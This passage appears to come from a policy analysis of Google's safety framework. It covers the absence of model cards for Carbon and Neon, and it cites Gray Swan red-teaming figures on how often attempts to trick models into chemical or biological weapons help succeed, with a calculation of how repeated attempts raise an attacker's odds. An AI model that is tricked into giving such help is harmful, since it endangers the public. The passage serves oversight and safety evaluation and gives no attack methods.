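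On 23 November, nearly four weeks after Google announced Carbon, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon. The page may have been out of date, or Google may have reported its assessments elsewhere. But under version 3.1, Google reassesses later models that are materially more capable, and Carbon's cyber results suggest that Carbon is one. If Carbon or Neon counts as a new frontier model under California's SB 53, Google also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments somewhere by the time it released the model.

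Outsiders did get some independent evidence about Neon from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. Gray Swan measures how often attempts to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons succeed. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* report dated 18 November, the day Neon was released, attempts succeeded 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons in a report dated a day earlier.

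An attacker who tries more than once can have a higher chance of success than the 5.7% rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 44% of the time against Neon (1 − 0.943¹⁰) and about 13% of the time against Astra (1 − 0.986¹⁰). In practice, attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a method that works can reuse it and someone with a bad method can fail repeatedly. The calculation also leaves out Google's ability to suspend an account after the first few suspicious conversations, and a successful trick in a test is still far from a working weapon.

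Gray Swan's figures are therefore not enough to determine whether Neon's risk was acceptable, but they show that a competitor's safeguards held up better on the same chemical test at almost the same time. If Google can count competitors' weak protections in its favour under version 3.1, it should also have to count stronger ones against itself. In a safety case for Neon, Google should explain why a success rate about four times as high was still low enough for release.
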